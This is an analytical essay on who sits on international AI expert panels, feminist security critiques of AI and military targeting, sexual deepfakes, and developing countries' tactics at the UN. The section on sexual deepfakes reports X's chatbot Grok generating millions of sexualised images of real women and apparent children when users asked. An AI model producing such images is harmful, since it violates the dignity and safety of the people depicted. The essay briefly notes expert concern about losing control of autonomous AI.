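| Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | 32 | 29 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated one each | Comment on drafts |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, since February 2026 | 40 | The Secretary-General proposed a list and the General Assembly appointed it | Write an annual scientific report |

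The Advisory Body, whose survey produced the figure of 118 countries, included officials, executives and academics. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a Zimbabwean-born executive at Google. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Scientific Panel describes the Advisory Body as temporary and policy-oriented, and the newer Panel as a standing scientific body.

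The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. The British government commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. According to the British government's July 2025 list of the report's advisers, the national nominees came from the countries invited to Bletchley, so Britain's 2023 guest list still determines which countries may nominate. The guest list includes only three African and three Latin American countries. Judging by job titles, at least 18 of the 31 advisers named in July 2025 worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation. One was a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the nominating countries in the 2026 edition.

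The advisers gave only technical feedback, and a separate team had full control of the text. The contributors' page of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers who worked under the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Of the 31 whose institutions are given, only Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing, worked for an organisation outside Europe and North America. African organisations such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Kenyan start-up Qhala reviewed drafts. The list of 29 countries therefore makes the report look much more diverse than the list of its writers does.

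The Scientific Panel's members write their own report. The UN invited applications in September and October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO reviewed them. The criteria in the UN's *Open Call for Candidates* were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General's final list had 19 women and 21 men, though these numbers don't measure how much influence the women have.

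### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly agreed by consensus in 2025 to create the Panel, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

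The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, and its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. But a government that regards AI as a strategic asset may still dislike an official source of evidence that it does not control. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

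Ukraine supported the Panel and joined a European statement welcoming it, but abstained because of one member, the Russian nominee Andrei Neznamov. He is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank, which the Ukrainian delegate saw as a possible conflict of interest. The UN's account of the meeting records no reason from Paraguay or Tunisia.

Supporters wanted different things from the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". Britain urged the members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Britain's proposal was the most useful for anyone worried about epistemic injustice, because outsiders can tell whether a member's evidence was treated unfairly only if they know how the Panel settles disputes.

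### Counting the Scientific Panel

The 40 biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* give each person's nationality, and most give enough detail about the person's job to tell where they work. The table below compares nationality with place of work by region. It also shows how many seats each region would have if the UN allocated them by population, using rounded figures for 2025.

| Region | By nationality | By workplace | In proportion to population |
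|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Asia | 12 | 9 | 23 |
| Europe, including Russia | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear from the biography | 0 | 5 | – |

By nationality, Africa's share of the members equals its share of the world's population. But only three of the eight African members clearly work on the continent: Vukosi Marivate in South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Four others work in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. The biography of Awa Bousso Dramé, from Cabo Verde, does not say where she works.

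The United States gains most when Panel members are counted by where they mainly work instead of by nationality. It has two members by nationality, the maximum, but seven members work mainly at American universities or companies, including citizens of Iran, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Counting Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio and also teaches at Columbia University, would make eight.

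Twenty of the Panel's members are nationals of Global South countries, counting China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Ten, including Ressa, have a workplace in the Global South, six work in Europe or North America, and it is hard to tell where the other four work. The list shows nobody who has moved from Europe or North America to the Global South.

If the 40 places were allotted by population, there would be one for every 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, and India would have seven. It has one, the same as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people. Europe has three times its share by population. But the UN is an organisation of states, and if it had allotted places by the number of states in each region, Africa would have had 11.

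No single measure is correct. Nationality is a reasonable guide to early experience and family ties, and a Senegalese professor at Princeton may know more about Dakar than any of her colleagues. Where members work is a better guide to who pays them, which data they can use and whose problems they meet every day. But location can also mislead. Tadesse, for example, works in Nairobi for an American company.

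### Comparing the findings

The Scientific Panel's report of July 2026 differs from the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 in both subject and emphasis, as would be expected if membership affects findings.

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They devote separate sections to criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The UN's experts cover most of these subjects and add farming, education, children's rights, the environment, languages and the concentration of economic power. Several of their cases come from poorer countries, such as the screening of over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. The UN's experts also report that machine translation into or from Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis"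 and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

The two groups differed more subtly on jobs. Both found signs that young workers in some occupations were losing out, but no clear effect on total employment. The Scientific Panel added that this evidence comes mainly from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

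The UN body's wider membership still took frontier risk seriously. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ways. Five months later, after several new models had come out, the UN's experts wrote that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking and that catastrophic outcomes were possible. This is further evidence that concern about such dangers extends beyond rich countries, although most of the 40 UN experts are computer scientists and their worries may reflect those of their profession more than those of their compatriots.

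These differences may reflect mandate as well as membership. The Safety Report's team narrowed its 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's work. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy and the environment, and it had a section on the gap between countries in AI research. A largely northern writing team therefore wrote about such subjects when its remit included them. Bengio's role also suggests that the mandate matters, since he leads both projects. As the UN Panel's co-chair, he said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU, but the contents page of his 2026 Safety Report has no section on that subject.

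The Safety Report and the UN Panel's report are not independent of each other. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, sit on the UN Panel. So does Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee on the 2025 list of advisers. The Panel's report cites the Safety Report repeatedly and takes from it the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before they have good evidence or risk acting too late. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat and was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report, told UN News (2026) that the Panel's findings on unequal benefits were "independently verified". That is too strong, because the Panel reviewed existing research without repeating the studies.

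The references give a better idea of how members influence a report. The Panel's claim that over 1,000 neglected languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems relies on a paper co-written by one of its members, Anna Korhonen. The Panel also cites work on African languages by another member, Tuka Alhanai. This research gives Africans substantive representation, because it addresses a concern that matters greatly to them, but not descriptive representation, because Korhonen is a Finn at Cambridge and Alhanai is an Emirati in Abu Dhabi. African members may well have pressed for the subject, but the Panel does not reveal who proposed or drafted each passage.

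Representation of different kinds of knowledge changed least. The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and its members acknowledge that research on AI's effects is concentrated in rich, English-speaking settings, so their synthesis has the same gaps they criticise. The Preliminary Report does not discuss colonialism or indigenous knowledge, and it mentions data labelling only as part of a supply chain that needs further study.

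The executive summary mistakenly presents a finding about the United States as if it applied everywhere. It states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60 per cent, a starting year of 1940, and limits the finding to the United States. The Panel also repeats the 2024 count of 118 countries as if it were current. Its members had about three months to write the report, which probably explains these mistakes better than their nationalities do.

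### The longer record of the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, has published six full assessments and is working on a seventh. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them. In 2011, Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar reported in *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* that about 45 per cent of countries, all of them developing ones, had never had an author. The share of authors from developing countries and former communist economies rose from 37 per cent of those initially chosen for the fifth assessment to 44 per cent for the sixth and just over half for the seventh.

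In *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report* (2016), Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues traced where contributors to the fifth assessment's volume on reducing emissions had studied and worked, and who had published with whom. American and British institutions had trained many of the contributors, including many from the South, and a small group wrote together regularly. Economists, engineers and natural scientists dominated. Corbera and colleagues concluded that recruiting from more countries might broaden the range of views less than people had assumed. The Scientific Panel could have the same problem. For example, Dramé earned her doctorate in London, and Carlos Coello Coello, the Mexican member, earned his in New Orleans.

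The authors' specialisms matter as well. Ford, Vanderbilt and Berrang-Ford (2012) checked the publications of 309 people working on the fifth assessment's volume about the effects of climate change and found that only nine had published on climate change and indigenous peoples. Adding authors from Peru or Kenya would not necessarily have changed this, because a Peruvian hydrologist may know no more about indigenous communities than a Norwegian one.

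The best-known case of southern influence on the IPCC came from governments. For the IPCC's second assessment, published in the mid-1990s, economists estimated the cost of deaths from climate change based partly on what people could afford to pay to avoid risk. The figures they used put the value of a life in a rich country at about 15 times that of a life in a poor country. India and other developing countries objected. Because governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line, these countries were able to have it rewritten to acknowledge the controversy, but the economists kept their figures in the underlying chapter.

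That episode was a success for substantive representation. It also bears on Fricker's point about concepts, because the economists' method gave less weight to the deaths of poorer people, and those who challenged it were mostly not experts in it. Governments have no such power over the Scientific Panel, whose findings don't need UN approval. This protects its scientists from political pressure, but it also makes excluded groups more dependent on the 40 members to notice what is missing.

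### Expertise, politics and capability

Some critics fear that choosing experts by region means turning away better ones. This fear has some basis in AI, where American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. A limit of two members per nationality must exclude many people who have worked on these models. But the Panel also has to assess AI in clinics, schools and farms, where experience of building frontier models is less useful. It had about 65 applicants for each place, enough to choose for both quality and balance. The Group of 77 (2026) had asked for merit-based selection with regional and academic diversity.

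Political appointment is a more serious worry. A government can nominate someone loyal rather than knowledgeable, and experts from authoritarian countries may be unable to speak freely. To address this, the Safety Report let governments nominate advisers but gave them no control over the text. The UN opened applications to everyone and required members to disclose their interests.

Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov, a Panel member employed by the state bank Sberbank, deserves an answer. The Preliminary Report lists Sberbank's GigaChat among the world's open-weight models and mentions the bank's AI conference as a place for dialogue. Both references are brief, and neither shows that Neznamov wrote it. The same passages on open models mention Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also sit on the Panel. Anyone who objects to Neznamov because the report mentions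 his employer should be equally concerned about them.

Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, think the debate puts too much weight on membership. In *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), they argue that the foundation of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision". By capability they mean a country's ability to evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build datasets and obtain computing power. They add that countries in the South differ so much in these abilities that one cannot speak for all. A Pacific island with no AI specialists, for example, gains little from an Indian professor's place on a panel, or from a report that none of its officials can apply.

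Their case for putting capacity-building first is strong, although it also matches the Chinese government's preference for that subject over others. It is a weaker reason to neglect who sits on expert panels, because panels are cheap. The Scientific Panel's only listed donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one American foundation, and their money would not buy many chips. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities to fund, and if the experts advising on that decision have never worked in a hospital with unreliable electricity, they may recommend the wrong equipment.

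Better-funded universities in the Global South would also change who can join such panels. The Scientific Panel's members from the South who work in Europe and North America have colleagues, students and computers there that many universities in their home countries cannot offer. A fellowship that paid for a laboratory in Dakar or Ouagadougou could bring some of their research home and give the next panel more candidates who work where evidence is scarcest.

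## Feminist arguments about AI and security

Nearly half of the 40 people on the UN's Scientific Panel are women. Feminist scholars of international relations would count that as progress, but most of their work is about how ideas of masculinity and femininity affect what governments treat as a threat and whose safety they overlook. These scholars use "gender" to mean the roles and traits that a society expects of men and women. These expectations affect men too. Soldiers may assume that a young man is a fighter, and officials may dismiss a male diplomat as soft if he urges restraint.

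### Tickner and Enloe

In a 1988 article, J. Ann Tickner criticised Hans Morgenthau, from whose theory of political realism generations of students had learned that states pursue power, defined as control over others. She argued that Morgenthau had mistaken traits that Western societies associate with men, such as independence and a wish to dominate, for human nature. People also cooperate and look after each other, she argued, and a theorist who leaves this out will see fewer ways to avoid war. In *Gender in International Relations* (1992), she widened the meaning of security to include protection from hunger, environmental damage and violence at home, so that even a well-armed state could have an insecure population.

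Cynthia Enloe began *Bananas, Beaches and Bases* (1989) by asking where the women were in international politics. She found them picking fruit on plantations, cleaning foreigners' houses, selling sex near military bases and entertaining guests as the unpaid wives of diplomats. Governments relied on this work but did not regard it as part of foreign policy. A researcher using her method today would study content moderators and the women whose photographs strangers upload to "nudify" apps, as well as the speakers at AI summits.

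### Cohn among the nuclear strategists

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) studied the civilians who developed American nuclear strategy, nearly all of them men. She first met them in 1984 at a two-week workshop for college teachers. She then spent a year at a university centre on defence technology, where she attended lectures, talked to analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She liked many of them and wanted to know how they could discuss mass killing so calmly.

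Part of Cohn's answer was their language, which she called "technostrategic". In it, dead civilians were "collateral damage", and a hydrogen bomb that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation was "clean". They also used sexual and domestic images. One lecturer described India's first nuclear test as India losing her virginity, and submarine crews called the missile compartment the Christmas tree farm. Cohn declined to infer anyone's motives from this imagery, which she thought came from the wider culture. She was more interested in how it made the work bearable.

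As she learned the language, she became less afraid of nuclear war and could go for days without thinking about the people it would kill. When she asked questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like an activist, and the closest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which referred to the numbers and types of weapons.

Her best example is an argument that a country attacking first would end up worse off than its victim. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. The attacker fires all 1,000, destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. By this reasoning the attacker has lost, even though its cities are intact and 1,000 nuclear bombs have exploded in the other country. The conclusion makes sense only if the analyst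 counts weapons and not people.

Cohn suspected that this language mostly served to justify decisions that governments had made for other reasons, and she did not claim that it caused the arms race. Many later summaries of her article leave this out. Her evidence is limited because it comes from one observer at one unnamed centre, and readers cannot check her quotations. *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2023) argues that scholars often cite the article but have done little further analysis of the kind it invited. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Larkin, 2025) considers the relevance of Cohn's article to a new nuclear age.

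### From missiles to AI races

Some official language about AI resembles the language Cohn heard. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, says in its first line that the United States is competing for "global dominance". At the Paris summit that February, JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The phrase presents caution as nervousness, much as Cohn's colleagues dismissed opponents of nuclear weapons as emotional. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" might mean a weapon firing on the wrong people, but the phrase does not make this clear. One project in the strategy, for AI simulations, is called Ender's Foundry, apparently after a novel in which a boy destroys a civilisation while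 believing that he is playing a war game.

Cohn also found that women learned the language as readily as men, and this seems true of the language used about AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the same Paris summit that the AI race was "far from being over".

Her claim that experts stop mentioning human death applies less well to AI, because researchers who worry about catastrophic AI mention it constantly. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Feminists can object, as Hobson and Corry do, that "humanity" in such statements is an abstraction, but the signatories were open about the human deaths they feared.

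In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also used a family image when he proposed giving advanced AI "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a mother is a rare case of a more intelligent being that a less intelligent one, her baby, can control. Hinton was calling for care rather than the victory Vance called for, but his proposal also assumes that mothers naturally put themselves last, which feminists have long disputed.

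The closest parallel concerns the countries excluded from the discussion. During the summer programme, Cohn heard lecturers discuss countries other than the United States, its allies and the Soviet Union only once, in a talk on the spread of nuclear weapons. The lecturer compared them to children whose parents had to set limits. Pakistan objects to being treated this way when it warns that pacing AI must not become gatekeeping. The parallel does not settle whether wider access to a dangerous model would be safe, since a patronising argument can still have a correct conclusion.

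A few striking quotations cannot show how common such language is, and even common language need not drive policy. One of Cohn's lecturers joked that the United States had put cruise and Pershing II missiles in Europe so that its allies could pat them. In December 1987, a few months after her article appeared, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy those missiles, despite the strategists' vocabulary. Likewise, the Trump administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, its main rival, for a share of the revenue, which an administration intent on dominating AI would presumably not do. Language probably has more effect on who gets heard, because an official who expects colleagues to call a safety concern "hand-wringing" has a reason not to raise it.

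### Who counts as a combatant

In war, assumptions about gender can affect whom soldiers kill. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Katherine Chandler of Georgetown University reviewed ten years of research on gender and machine learning and considered what it meant for armed forces.

She asks what data would teach a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians when fighters wear no uniform. If developers used records of the war in Afghanistan, where troops often relied on sex and age, the model would probably learn to treat men of fighting age as possible targets and women and children as civilians. It would then apply this rough judgement as a rule in the next war. Deleting sex and age from the data might not help, because the model could pick up the same pattern from clothing or other clues. Male civilians would be in most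 danger, although a system could also fail to recognise women who fight.

American forces made similar assumptions without AI. *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (Shoker, 2018) starts from a 2012 *New York Times* report that the Obama administration excluded all "military-age males" in areas of drone warfare from its count of civilian casualties. The category covered all males aged 16 or over.

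*Embodying algorithmic war* (Wilcox, 2017) examines an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for hours before American helicopters fired on them. Local elders counted 23 villagers dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16. Transcripts that the *Los Angeles Times* obtained show the crew doubting reports of children in the convoy and treating the passengers' prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. Wilcox argues that gender and race still influenced the decision, and that screens and data helped the crew to see farmers and shopkeepers as a hostile force. Because people made every judgement, the case shows how bias can survive the use of sophisticated technology, but it is not direct evidence about algorithms. According to PRIO's *Book Review*, *On Posthuman War* argues that computing now shapes violence in ways that the concepts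 of race and gender cannot fully explain.

An April 2024 report on Gaza in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* is closer to Chandler's scenario. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that it was wrong in about one case in ten, and that staff often spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. A companion system that signalled when a suspect had gone home to his family was called "Where's Daddy?", a domestic image like those in Cohn's article. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems only helped analysts. If the officers were right, the bias lay as much in the human check as in the software.

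Chandler wants armed forces to review how each system represents men and women, and governments to suspend or ban systems that would make gendered harm worse. She recognises a contradiction in the first proposal, because developers would need better data about the people a system might target to correct its errors, and many of those people have good reason not to want armies to hold that data.

### Gender in the autonomous weapons talks

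Since 2017, a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. UNIDIR (2024) records how gender entered the talks. In 2017 and 2018, delegates spoke of including gender perspectives and more women. From 2019 they discussed bias in data and algorithms, and from 2021 they treated gender bias as one of the risks that states should reduce. Gender bias remained on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but was missing from the group's final documents. In 2024 several states submitted a paper on how to address bias in these weapons. According to Biometric Update's *In a military context bias in AI reflects the decisions*, the political scientist Ingvild Bode told the group in March 2024 that an algorithm might mistake people for combatants because of their age,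 gender or skin tone.

References to gender can easily be dropped because the group decides by consensus. The experts' *Rolling text* (2025) opens by stating that no part has reached consensus until every part has. A single delegation can therefore block a sentence about gender, or trade its removal for something else. Delegations also dispute single words. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that he removed a much-debated paragraph from the 2026 draft report because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties.

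On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 member states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument but postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among seven states leading the effort for a binding protocol. A campaign group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts more than half of the world's governments as supporters, although JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

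### Sexual deepfakes

Most women will never be near an autonomous weapon, but anyone with a photograph online can be the target of a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or having sex. In 2018 someone put the face of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, a prominent critic of the government, on a pornographic video that spread widely. Ayyub later wrote that the experience had made her censor herself, which makes the attack a political matter as well as a private one.

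The tools have since become far easier to use. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes images of people in swimwear, and the researchers did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

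Governments seldom treat this as a matter of international security, and those that signed the Paris Declaration prioritized other dangers. Their ranking makes sense if security means preventing a single event that kills many people, but under Tickner's definition it leaves out a form of violence that already affects millions of people individually.

Yet sexual deepfakes have produced much firmer law than frontier risk has. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has made it an offence to create sexual deepfakes without consent, and EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise sharing them. Indonesia and then Malaysia, which usually follow rules made elsewhere, blocked Grok in January 2026, before any other government.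 The blocks led X, an American company, to promise safeguards within weeks, and both countries then restored access. Indonesia's communications minister described sexual deepfakes as a violation of citizens' security as well as their dignity.

Victims may therefore gain little from being on the security agenda, and could end up worse off if leaders used it to justify exceptional powers. Digital rights groups already warn that people could abuse the American law to remove legitimate material. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

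### Which women?

Postcolonial feminists add that women do not all need protection from the same things, or want it from the same people. In *Under Western Eyes* (1984), Chandra Talpade Mohanty criticised Western feminists who wrote about "Third World women" as one group of poor, tradition-bound victims. She preferred studies that began with particular women's work and circumstances, such as Maria Mies's research on lacemakers in Narsapur, India. In AI, a female executive in California and a female moderator in Nairobi may have opposite interests over moderators' pay. Chandler could find no statistics on the gender of online contract workers, so it is hard to say how many are women.

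Empires have often used the protection of women to justify their rule. Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak summed up the British ban on widow-burning in India as "white men are saving brown women from brown men". She objected that neither the British nor the Indian men who opposed the ban had recorded what the widows thought, though she did not defend the practice. The villagers in Uruzgan died in the war in Afghanistan, which Laura Bush, then America's first lady, described in November 2001 as also a fight for women's rights and dignity.

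National governments can misuse the same argument. Indonesia had a law against spreading indecent material online long before it blocked Grok. In 2018 its Supreme Court used that law to convict Baiq Nuril, a school employee who had recorded her headmaster's obscene phone call as evidence of harassment. The president granted her amnesty the following year. A law against deepfakes is safer for women if it depends on whether the victim consented rather than on an official's idea of decency.

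### Three separate demands

People who ask for "a gender perspective" on AI may want more women involved in decisions, more attention to gendered harm, or a different idea of security. Achieving one does not guarantee the others.

Women make up about a third of the diplomats at disarmament meetings such as the autonomous weapons talks, according to UNIDIR. Equal access to these jobs is fair whether or not it changes policy. Its effect on policy is less certain, since women at Cohn's centre learned to talk like everyone else. Chandler quotes UN Women's claim that peace agreements are more likely to last 15 years if women helped to negotiate them. But governments that are serious about peace may also be more likely to invite women, so the correlation does not show that women's participation made the agreements last.

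Men as well as women can draw attention to gendered harm, and they can do so without challenging a weapon's purpose. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) summarises a Geneva meeting of 36 experts, including military lawyers and humanitarian workers, who discussed gender analysis as a practical way to help militaries use AI lawfully. For instance, knowing that men in a town carry rifles to weddings might prevent an unlawful attack, and it could also make a lawful attack more precise.

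Some feminists object to letting machines make decisions about killing at all. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which women from both sides of the First World War founded in 1915, takes this position and follows the weapons talks closely. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) stresses the need for strong rules on human control. A targeting system that made equally few mistakes about men and women would satisfy many of the experts in Geneva, but not the League. The League's position is consistent, though it has to explain what a country should do if an enemy deploys such weapons first.

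### How strong is the evidence?

Much of this work is interpretive. Wilcox analyses one attack in detail, and Lindsay Clark's *Grim reapers* uses interviews with former British drone crews to question the usual division between masculine and feminine. Such studies can explain what people thought they were doing, which error rates cannot, but they cannot show how often gender changes a decision, and careful readers may disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

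UNIDIR states that a review of 133 AI systems found gender bias in 44 per cent of them. The original article, by Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (2021), covered only systems already known to be biased. The figure is therefore the share of biased systems that showed gender bias, and it can't be used to estimate how common bias is in AI systems generally.

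Chandler tested no military systems for her 2021 report, and she acknowledged that most of the evidence came from civilian ones. In a later article she argued that diplomats should not use the need for more research as a reason to ignore gender. Her argument is persuasive as a case for testing, which costs far less than a weapons programme. A ban on particular systems needs more support, either from test results or from a moral argument against autonomous killing that applies regardless of the results.

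Armed forces could supply much of the missing evidence. Many states already review new weapons for legality before using them, as Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Just Security's *Gendering the Legal Review of New Means and Methods of Warfare* notes that the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews does not mention gender. Reviewers could show a target-recognition system pictures of armed and unarmed men and women from several regions, and record how often it mistook civilians in each group for fighters. They could then give the same test to the soldiers who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

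## How developing countries use the United Nations

The experts negotiating on autonomous weapons decide by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a decision. The UN General Assembly can decide by vote. Each of its 193 members has one vote, and most questions need only a simple majority. Important ones, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of those voting, which is 129 if every member takes part. The Group of 77 (G77), despite its name, has more than 130 members, enough to pass any resolution if they all agree.

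Developing countries cannot use the UN General Assembly to compel other governments to act, because its resolutions are recommendations, except those on the UN's own budget and organisation. The Assembly can set up a panel on AI or hold an annual conference, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model for testing. Developing countries therefore use it mainly to influence what governments discuss, where they meet and who runs the meeting.

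### Votes, drafts and chairs

Seventy-seven developing countries formed the Group of 77 in June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which Raúl Prebisch led. The chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay held it in 2026.

On economic subjects the group often writes the first draft of a resolution, so other governments have to bargain for changes. Working as a bloc also helps small missions, since three diplomats cannot follow every negotiation in New York but can rely on the group's negotiator to defend an agreed position. That position has to suit more than 130 governments, so members tend to leave out whatever divides them.

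When the Assembly wants a text that everyone can accept, its president usually asks two ambassadors to lead the talks, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one. These co-facilitators consult the members, write each draft and judge when a compromise is ready. They are supposed to be impartial, so an ambassador from the South cannot simply insert the G77's demands. But they choose the wording that other members have to respond to, and a country can do this without great wealth or computing power. Zambia and Sweden led the final negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. For the second Global Dialogue, the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

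Developing countries also try to move subjects out of forums that rich countries control, a tactic the legal scholar Laurence Helfer calls regime shifting. The OECD has long led the writing of rules on how countries divide the right to tax multinational companies. In November 2023, African governments won a vote in a General Assembly committee on their proposal for a UN tax convention, by 125 to 48 with nine abstentions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* links the tax talks to those on AI because in both, governments value the UN as the only forum where every country can help shape the rules.

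The tax talks also show the limits of this tactic. The United States walked out in February 2025, and a convention cannot bind a country that refuses to join. Rich countries change forums too. The United States, for example, gave up on source-code clauses at the World Trade Organization and got them from ten partners separately.

### The New International Economic Order

Developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly most ambitiously in the 1970s. Oil exporters had roughly quadrupled the price of oil in 1973 and 1974, and other countries that sold raw materials hoped to gain by acting together too. Algeria requested a special session, where the Assembly adopted a declaration and programme of action for a New International Economic Order on 1 May 1974. Developing countries wanted stable and fair prices for their raw materials, authority over foreign companies on their territory,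 easier access to technology and more influence at the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

The declaration passed without a vote, although several rich countries recorded reservations. That December the Assembly voted on a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which would have let governments decide under their own laws how to compensate foreign owners whose property they nationalised. The Assembly adopted it with 120 votes in favour and 10 abstentions. Six countries voted against it, including the United States, Britain and West Germany.

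The six votes against the 1974 Charter mattered in 1977, when the French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy arbitrated a dispute over Libya's nationalisation of two American companies' oil concessions. He accepted the Assembly's 1962 resolution on natural resources as a statement of existing law because both rich and poor countries had supported it, but he did not accept the Charter as such because the main industrial countries had not. A modest resolution that everyone accepts can therefore carry more legal weight than a more ambitious one passed over the objections of the states it is meant to restrain.

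The campaign did bring some gains. In 1979, lower tariffs on developing countries' exports gained a permanent legal basis in trade rules. The UN opened a centre to study multinational companies. Governments agreed in 1980 to create a Common Fund to help steady commodity prices, but they gave it $750 million, not the $6 billion UNCTAD had proposed. The fund came into force only in 1989, four years after the collapse of the international tin agreement, one of the price schemes it might have supported.

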